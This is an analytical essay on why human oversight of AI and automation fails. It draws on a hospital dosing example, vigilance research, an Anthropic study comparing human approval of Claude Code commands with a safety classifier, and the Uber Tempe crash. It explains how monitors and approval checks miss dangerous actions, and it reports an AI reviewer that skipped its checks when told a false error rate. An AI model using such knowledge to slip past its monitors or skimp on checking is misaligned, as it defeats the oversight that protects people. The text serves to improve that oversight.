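### False alarms and the threshold for objecting

A doctor who rejected every letter would catch 100% of the errors but would also reject every correct letter. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore sets a fixed rate of false alarms before calculating how many errors a checker will detect.

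Suppose the hospital's doctors catch 85 wrong doses but also object to 5% of the 19,900 sound letters. They raise 995 false alarms, so only 8% of their objections are right. That share is low because sound letters outnumber defective ones by 199 to 1, not because the doctors are poor judges. If each false alarm takes five minutes to resolve, the doctors spend 83 hours a month on letters with nothing wrong.

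Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from response bias, both of which affect these numbers. Sensitivity is how well overseers can tell errors from sound outputs, and response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

One can picture each letter as raising some level of suspicion in the doctor, who objects when it passes a threshold. Letters with wrong doses raise more suspicion on average than correct letters, but the two groups overlap, because some correct letters look odd and some wrong doses look normal. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also stops more correct letters. To catch more errors without more false alarms, the doctor has to get better at telling the two groups apart.

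The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a distance on a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the hospital's doctors, d′ is 1.04 − (−1.64), or about 2.7. If they keep that sensitivity, act on every objection and change only their threshold, the results are:

| Threshold for objecting | Wrong doses caught (of 100) | Sound letters stopped | Objections that are right | Best threshold if a miss costs |
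|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 64 | 199 | 24% | 14 times as much as a false alarm |
| Middle | 85 | 995 | 8% | 88 times as much |
| Low | 99 | about 7,200 | 1.4% | about 2,800 times as much |

The hospital could thus reach 99% just by making its doctors more suspicious, but they would then stop more than a third of the sound letters. To reach 99% while still stopping only 5% of the sound letters, they would need a d′ of about 4.

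The last column applies a rule from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), counting only the losses caused by mistakes. Under this rule, an overseer should require stronger evidence before objecting when errors are rarer, and less evidence when a miss is worse relative to a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes five minutes, the middle threshold is best when missing a wrong dose is as bad as losing a little over seven hours of work. A serious overdose is surely worse than that, so these doctors probably object too rarely. The low threshold would be burdensome too, since resolving its false alarms would take about 600 hours a month.

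Telling doctors to "take more care" may only make them quicker to flag a problem, whereas showing them the prescribing record should make them better at telling real errors from correct output. Either could raise the share of errors they catch, so the hospital also has to track false alarms to know which has happened.

An overseer's catch rate can be misleading because it leaves out the correct answers the overseer rejects. In *Beyond accuracy*, five AI models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. On average, they rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations, however the researchers presented them. But the most susceptible model also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and this rose to 96% when recommendations came with a more detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked them. The reviews always contained the evidence of the error,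 so the high catch rate may not carry over to harder checks.

Overseers also need to know what counts as an error. They can usually tell whether a dose is wrong by checking the prescribing record. Langer and colleagues point out that overseers looking for unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness, and that two careful people with different standards would object to different outputs.

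### When every overseer misses the same errors

The hospital might ask a second doctor to check every letter. If each doctor misses 15% of the errors and their misses are independent, the second doctor will miss 15% of the 15 errors that the first missed. On average, 2.25 wrong doses a month would reach patients.

Now suppose that 10 of the 100 errors look right to everyone, perhaps because they are outdated doses and both doctors read only the draft. Each doctor also misses 5 of the other 90, independently of the other doctor. Each still catches 85%, but on average about 10.3 errors get past both of them, made up of the 10 that look right and about 0.3 from the other 90. A third doctor with the same draft would barely help, because the missing information is a common cause of all three doctors' failure to catch those 10 errors.

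Multiplying the doctors' overall miss rates is therefore a mistake. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) measures each check against the errors that survived the checks before it. In the hospital's case, the second doctor misses 69% of the errors that the first missed. Software that reliably compared each dose with the prescribing record would catch every outdated dose, as long as the record was correct.

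Nuclear engineers have a standard way to allow for linked human errors. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from 1983, assumes that one failure makes a second more likely, and moves the chance of the second part of the way towards certainty. "Low" dependence closes 5% of the gap, "moderate" one seventh and "high" half. With the doctors' 15% miss rate, low dependence would let 2.9 of every 100 errors past both of them, moderate 4.1 and high 8.6. Complete dependence would let through all 15 that the first doctor missed.

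These fractions are less exact than they look. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the fractions never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them for more than four decades. Yang and Park's preliminary estimates, from students operating a simulated reactor, ranged from about 20% to 100% of the gap across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, so the range is mainly evidence that no single fraction is safe to assume.

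Why people miss an error matters more than how many of them check. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, trace linked failures in nuclear plants to a shared, mistaken picture of the situation. One doctor accidentally skipping a line doesn't make another more likely to skip it, but two doctors who wrongly believe that the draft reflects the latest prescription will probably make the same mistake. Whaley and Kelly warn against assuming such links without a specific reason, but also against assuming that a different crew must be independent. New information can break the link if it changes what people believe, so a second doctor should start from the prescribing record.

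Omissions are especially likely to go unnoticed. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document points to a precedent it leaves out. A lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. A missing allergy in a patient's letter poses the same problem. Naito cites a study that found an omission rate of 3.45% in AI-written clinical summaries, more than twice the hallucination rate of 1.47%.

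### Whether a better assistant makes patients less safe

People may oversee a more reliable system less carefully, because they almost never find an error and so have less reason to keep looking. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which human effort can fall as AI accuracy rises. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the pay needed to keep overseers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer.

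However, harm can fall even when oversight gets worse. Suppose an update cuts the assistant's wrong doses from 100 a month to 10, while the doctors' catch rate falls from 85% to 30%. Seven wrong doses a month would then reach patients instead of 15. Even if the doctors stopped checking altogether, only 10 would reach them.

A modest improvement is more dangerous. If the update only halved the wrong doses to 50 and the catch rate still fell to 30%, 35 would get through. The doctors would have to keep catching at least 70% for patients to be no worse off than before.

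In Lijo's model, improving the AI could instead speed up the work. If the overseer knows the true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm from a missed error, they check less as the AI improves and let through about as many errors as before. Further improvement reduces that number only once errors are too rare to be worth checking for.

Overseers who overestimate the AI do worse. Lijo tested this with an AI model reviewing financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. This is weak evidence about doctors because the test used one AI reviewer with costs written into its instructions, but the hospital should still tell its doctors the current error rate after each update.

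Higher volume can also undo the gain. If the improved assistant drafts ten times as many letters, 100 a month are defective again, and at a 30% catch rate 70 wrong doses reach patients. Each letter is still safer than it was originally, with a wrong dose in about 1 in 2,900 compared with 1 in 1,300, but more patients are harmed in total. If doctors would otherwise have written the extra letters by hand, the comparison should include the errors they would have made.

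One hospital may not have enough patients for a tenfold rise, but a supplier could reach that volume by selling to ten hospitals. Naito gives a similar example in which applications to a review agency triple while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

The catch rate would probably fall below 30% if the same doctors had ten times as many letters. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who check a draft only if it seems risky enough. As the team gets busier, time spent on one draft delays more of the others, so the reviewers check only the riskier drafts and leave more unchecked.

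The hospital might not see any of this in its records because, as Naito points out, institutions observe only the errors they detect. A fall in the doctors' corrections from 85 a month to 43 could mean that the assistant makes half as many errors, with 7 or 8 escaping, or that the doctors catch only 43 of the same 100, with 57 escaping.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every escape equally. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrong doses are tenfold overdoses and the other 80 are slightly out of date. Doctors who catch 19 of the overdoses and 66 of the outdated doses have a catch rate of 85%. Doctors who catch only 5 of the overdoses but all 80 outdated doses have the same catch rate, but they miss 15 overdoses instead of one. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends assessing the severity of a harm, its probability and the chance of detecting the error before it does damage. The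 hospital could do this by setting a separate limit and calculating a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can also introduce errors. If the doctors wrongly change the dose in 1% of the sound letters they stop, the 995 false alarms at the middle threshold would create about 10 new wrong doses, for a total of 25 with the 15 escapes. The low threshold would result in about 73 wrong doses, because it lets only one of the assistant's errors through but the doctors would add about 72. The high threshold would result in about 38, so the middle one would be the safest of the three.

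Finally, the hospital doesn't know q exactly. If it found 5 wrong doses in a sample of 1,000 letters, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.16%, or 32 to 233 defective letters a month. At an 85% catch rate, between 5 and 35 of these would escape. Keeping escapes to one a month could require a catch rate anywhere from 97% to 99.6%.

A larger sample would narrow that range, but only after the hospital had settled what counts as a defect. *One note in three* (2026) examines three AI tools that write up medical consultations. When the researchers changed only the review standard, the share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97%. The hospital's figure of 1 in 200 could also shift, depending on whether its checkers counted a correct dose with the wrong timing as an error.

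## Overseers who stop paying attention

The hospital calculations used a fixed catch rate for the doctors. But even willing, well-trained people tend to check less well the longer they go on, and they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### The decline over a long watch

In the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to concentrate, yet they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied it in the laboratory.

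Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer tick around a clock-like dial and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. According to Gizmodo, the pointer made about 12 double jumps per half-hour, and people usually watched for two hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a survey of the research, reports that in the results Mackworth published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly.

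Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have since found it in many other monitoring tasks. At least half of the decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes. In some experiments, however, people monitored as many as 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, although their detection was far from perfect throughout.

Mackworth also looked for remedies. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) recounts that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or even eliminate the decline, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A hospital that responded to missed doses with a memo asking doctors to take more care would be trying the remedy that failed in Mackworth's laboratory.

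Researchers still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or just become more reluctant to report what they see. Two research teams analysed this question in 1963 and reached opposite conclusions.

In 2016 Thomson and colleagues argued that many apparent losses of sensitivity are artefacts. People in short, easy experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, so someone who has only become more reluctant to report a signal looks less able to detect one. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored much of the earlier evidence. People may also stop looking for a while. When researchers reanalysed a large set of results in 2022 and allowed for such lapses, the evidence for a loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate think several causes often operate at once.

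The answer affects what an organisation should do. If doctors have become too reluctant to object, telling them the true error rate might help. If they are daydreaming, they will not notice the wrong dose, so a break is more likely to help.

Some of the decline may be reasonable. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tended to expect more signals at first than there were. As they learned the true rate, they reported fewer signals, and so missed more real ones.

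### Why people miss rare errors

A letter stays on the screen until the doctor signs it, unlike Mackworth's double jump, which was over in a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction about radiologists, who can study a scan for as long as they choose. One might therefore expect them to find rare abnormalities as reliably as common ones.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

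Some of these misses were accidental responses. People who have answered "no" many times in a row may do so again before they can stop themselves, but they can catch such mistakes if they are allowed to correct their last answer. A doctor could be given a minute to withdraw a signed letter, but a developer who approves a harmful command usually can't take the approval back, because the command runs immediately.

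Slips are only part of the explanation. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) summarises the usual account that people who seldom find a target demand stronger evidence before reporting one and give up the search sooner.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread these over nine months so that cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, compared with 0.3% normally. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%.

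Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so those tumours were visible to a specialist who expected cancers.

The clinic and the study session differed in more than how common cancer was. For example, the radiologists may have faced interruptions only in the clinic. But they also had more reason to be careful there, because they believed they were reading current patients' scans. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

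The hospital's wrong doses, at 1 letter in 200, are about as rare as the cancers in this study. Particular kinds of error are rarer. If a fifth of the wrong doses were tenfold overdoses, those would occur in 0.1% of letters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which people played a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items to find. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The doctors might do better than the players, because a tenfold overdose is easier to spot than a small knife in a suitcase.

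The effect does not appear in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer abnormalities, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. If so, the hospital has another reason to put the prescribing record beside the draft, since that makes the draft easier to check.

Wolfe's team tried seven other remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also produced more false alarms.

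### Trusting a machine that is usually right

Radiologists form their own opinion of a scan as they read it, whereas the hospital's doctors start from the assistant's output. Two further problems arise when people check a machine's work.

Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. Suppose an AI assistant's draft lists a dose of 50 mg and the prescribing record lists 5 mg. A complacent doctor doesn't open the record, while a doctor with automation bias sees the difference but assumes that the assistant has newer information.

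In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and found both in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias. Complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report on a fatal crash in Arizona, cites evidence of complacency in air traffic control, aviation accidents and the grounding of a passenger ship. It also cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. From this evidence and its own investigations, the NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures.

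In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, wrote that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. That includes noticing when the automation fails, the kind of monitoring Mackworth had shown people do badly. Bainbridge also expected operators to lose the skills they would need to take over.

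Bainbridge was writing about control rooms and cockpits, but the hospital has made a similar change. Its doctors had to think about the dose when they wrote their own letters, whereas now they check the assistant's drafts and can sign them without thinking about it.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The older experiments used dials, scans and early automation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a much larger test involving the company's AI coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the user must approve many commands before the agent runs them. In auto mode, a classifier (a separate automated check) reviews the commands instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

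Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

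The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command after the classifier, they would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or 5%, but would have caught about 16 at the rate they caught commands overall. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, so the two checks were not independent.

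Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop among testers looks like Mackworth's decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts quickly might have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

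Testers' poor performance at the start of a session matters more than their later decline. Even then, they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, which fatigue is unlikely to explain. They may already have learned to expect harmless prompts. Some may not have understood the command, since Anthropic does not report whether they could recognise it as dangerous when asked directly. But even if half of the testers could not recognise it and none of them blocked it, the other half would have caught only 27%.

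The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers were not risking their own files, which may have made them careless. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a developer working alone.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product in an announcement that made it the default, and the company benefits if customers let its agent work longer without interruption. It does not say who chose the dangerous commands, and a classifier built to stop destructive actions may do especially well on obvious ones. It also does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the classifier blocked, so part of the classifier's advantage may come from blocking more commands overall. These limitations probably do not explain the whole gap, and the testers' 13.6% would be low even without the comparison. Anthropic reports that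 auto mode also matched or outperformed manual approval in its other tests, which included attacks by outside specialists and a review of real sessions.

### What users do outside the experiment

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users are approving by reflex, although it acknowledges that most commands are probably safe. The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are paying attention, because attentive users would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands deserved approval.

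Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. A plan describes the whole task, so users can compare it with what they wanted done. They may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a single command. The contrast between plans and commands therefore doesn't reflect attention alone, but it does suggest that an agent can make better use of people's judgement by consulting them about a few larger decisions than by asking about each command.

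Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change or delete files.

Before Anthropic published these results, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said the main risks under auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to Willison, a software developer who interviewed Wu. Judging by the testers, the average reviewer is a low standard, but it is the relevant one for a company that would otherwise rely on its ordinary customers. Someone responsible for a bank's live systems should be held to a higher standard. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves.

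### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

The driving system could not predict that a pedestrian would cross there. Uber knew that people did, because its operators routinely encountered them and its training covered them. The system's classification of Herzberg also kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been. As a result, it did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it classified her as a bicycle.

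The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and a camera facing the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking for one second | About to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
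| 0.02 | Operator takes over | Begins to steer left |

Uber added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

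The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched them off while its system was driving. Uber's radars could interfere with Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by a British research organisation, a standard version of the car could also avoid the collision or slow down considerably.

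The operator thus had to make up for a system that did not expect jaywalkers, a delay before emergency braking and the loss of Volvo's safeguards. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each vehicle, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test vehicles. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, used two people per vehicle.

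Wolfe's results with paired searchers suggest that a second person will not necessarily pay attention. But a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a television show playing on the operator's phone.

### Carelessness and an unsustainable task

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator of a self-driving Uber SUV, had a show streaming on a phone for the whole trip. Vasquez looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. About 6 seconds before the SUV hit a pedestrian, Vasquez looked down again, and looked up about one second before impact. Tempe police concluded that the show was *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

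In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors had still not decided whether to charge Vasquez, the operator, when the NTSB released its documents that November, according to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019). A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

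There is a good case for holding the operator responsible. Uber prohibited phone use, and its three weeks of training taught operators to keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The show was also playing from the start of the trip, so the operator's inattention was not the gradual decline that Mackworth measured.

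The NTSB nevertheless called the prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". That description is lenient for watching television at the wheel, but the repetitive job made the temptation predictable. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

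Uber found those 18 through infrequent checks of its in-car video, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number may have been higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Uber had given Vasquez a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision and lack of safeguards against operator complacency among the contributing factors.

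Even if every operator had obeyed the phone rule, some would still have let their minds wander on the seventieth uneventful loop, and a lapse of a few seconds at the wrong moment could have had the same result. In 2000, the researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling people complacent just because they had missed a failure, since even someone who divided their attention as well as possible would miss some. They wanted to compare a person's monitoring with what good monitoring could achieve. Vasquez was careless by that standard, but a company deciding whether to rely on its operators also needs to know how often careful ones would fail.

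Uber's changes after the crash addressed both problems. It restored the second operator and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two hours. Even two hours is far longer than the half-hour it took Mackworth's volunteers to begin missing signals, although driving offers more to look at than a clock.

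The company also relied less on the operator. It left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and changed the software to account for jaywalkers. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the vehicle began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time without the operator's help.

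## Overseers who cannot judge the output or keep up

Unlike the operator in Tempe, who was not watching the road, some overseers pay close attention and still let errors through. A doctor can read every word of a letter without knowing that the dose it gives is dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. Another doctor may know this but miss the error because there are 300 more letters to sign that afternoon.

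### Doctors paired with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study in which 48 doctors classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. The researchers told the doctors that the system had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that nine were correct in the first ten recordings, six in the next ten, then five, then none.

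Half of the doctors saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change it. Their first answers, given without help, did not get significantly worse as the study went on.

| Stage | AI correct | Doctors correct after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below unaided doctors |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below unaided doctors |
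| 4 | 0% | 58%, again below unaided doctors |

The AI was wrong every time in the last stage, so the doctors' accuracy there is also the share of its errors they overruled. That share was 58%, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

In the last stage, doctors who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected committing first to protect doctors from the AI's influence. With 24 doctors in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the results show no sign of that benefit. The AI was always wrong by then, so any doctor who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

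Afterwards, only six of the 48 doctors mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. The doctors had an extra clue in the last stage, where the image of each heart sound came from a different recording than the audio.

Automation bias may explain part of this. Schlicker and colleagues also noticed that the doctors' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. They tentatively suggest that doctors who had heard the 96% figure took each disagreement with the AI as evidence that they themselves were wrong.

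The study was small, and 18 of the participants counted as doctors were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Real systems may fail less abruptly, and a doctor on a ward would know more about the patient, which could make some errors easier to catch. But participants worked in a quiet room with headphones, and wards are busier.

A gradual decline would be even harder for a single doctor to notice. If the hospital's letter-writing assistant began to make twice as many errors, a doctor who signs 500 letters a month would get five with a wrong dose instead of two or three, and could easily attribute the increase to chance. Across the whole hospital, the number would rise from 100 to 200 a month, and someone counting the errors would almost certainly notice.

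### When the AI is better than its overseer

In the first stage of the heart-sound study, the doctors lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 81%. They must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some of its mistakes.

For a yes-or-no decision, the accuracy of the two together is:

**Combined accuracy = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c**

The overseer improves on the AI only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers the overseer catches, and w is the share of correct answers the overseer wrongly overturns. If the AI is right 73% of the time, the overseer must be more than 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a correct one. The required ratio rises to 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time and to 199 at 99.5%. An overseer who improves the results of a weak system can therefore worsen those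 of a stronger one, even if their judgement stays the same.

Experiments broadly fit this pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, nearly all of which left the final decision to a person. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = +0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

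People and the AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54).

Two of the experiments show the difference clearly, because they used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
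| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust themselves over the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were only a little better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

Relying on an overseer as a compensating control is awkward because the person adds most when the AI is worse at the task than they are, yet organisations often adopt AI for work that it does better than their staff.

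In the heart-sound study, unaided doctors were more accurate than the AI from the second stage on, but seeing its answers still made them less accurate. Being more accurate than the system is apparently not enough if overseers believe the system is more accurate than they are.

These experiments are several years old, and most predate current AI models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the 2022 and 2023 studies, taken by themselves, showed no overall gain or loss from combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two working alone. That result might have raised hopes that the problem was fading.

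Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only small samples of their work. Still, this analysis shares almost no studies with the earlier one and reaches the same conclusion.

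When an AI is far better at a task than the people overseeing it, much of its advantage can be lost. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues in which doctors worked through diagnostic cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%, so most of what it could have contributed never reached the doctors' final answers.

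Some pairings of people and AI do work. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 specialists diagnosed growths in 504 colonoscopy videos with and without an AI's advice. They followed the advice more readily when it was correct than when it was wrong, and with it they performed better than they did without it and better than the AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* also found that people and AI did better when they divided the work, although studies that divide the work may differ in other ways.

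Most of these experiments count every mistake equally, but a hospital would not. It might accept a few needless corrections to prevent one overdose. Participants also usually had to choose between the AI's judgement and their own, whereas a doctor who doubts a dose can look it up.

### When checking is easier than doing the work

Defenders of human oversight often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. This is true for some tasks. A computer can take years to find the two large prime numbers that multiply to a given number, but anyone with a calculator program can confirm the answer in seconds.

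The hospital's letters have some of the same advantage. To choose a dose, a doctor has to weigh the diagnosis, the patient's kidney function and the other drugs the patient takes. Once that decision is recorded, a reviewer can easily catch a wrong dose in a letter by comparing it with the record, which exists independently of the draft.

When an AI classifies a heart sound, the doctor has no such record to check the answer against and has to listen to the sound and classify it too. In work like this, an overseer can hardly be better at checking the output than at doing the task, so an overseer who is worse than the AI at the task has no easier way to check its output.

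Computer code falls somewhere in between. A developer can check that a program gives the right results in a hundred test cases. Running those tests takes far less time than writing the program, but it does not show what the program does in untested cases, or whether it also does something nobody asked for.

Checking time matters financially because organisations use AI to save labour. In Lijo's model, a doctor needed 4.6 minutes per letter to catch 99% of wrong doses. If writing a letter by hand took five minutes, careful checking would save only 24 seconds. A manager who had promised larger savings could deliver them only by making the check easier or accepting a worse one.

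Reviewing a draft may actually save time with heart ultrasounds. *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time* (Buzby, 2026) describes a trial in which cardiologists reviewed draft reports and could not tell which ones an AI had written. The AI's interpretations were no worse than people's by the trial's standard. But cardiologists could save time because a draft makes the scan easier to read or because they look at the scan less closely. Good average results don't show which, since a careless reviewer of good drafts would also produce good reports.

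### Seeing only the system's own account

Even an easy comparison fails if both sides come from the same source. Suppose the supplier adds a panel listing the patient's current drugs beside each draft letter. If the assistant fills in the panel from the same outdated copy of the record it used for the letter, both will show the same wrong dose, and a doctor who compares them every time will still miss the error.

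As a remedy, suppliers often have the AI explain its answers. An explanation can direct the overseer to something worth checking, but it comes from the system being checked. Vaccaro and colleagues found in a 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

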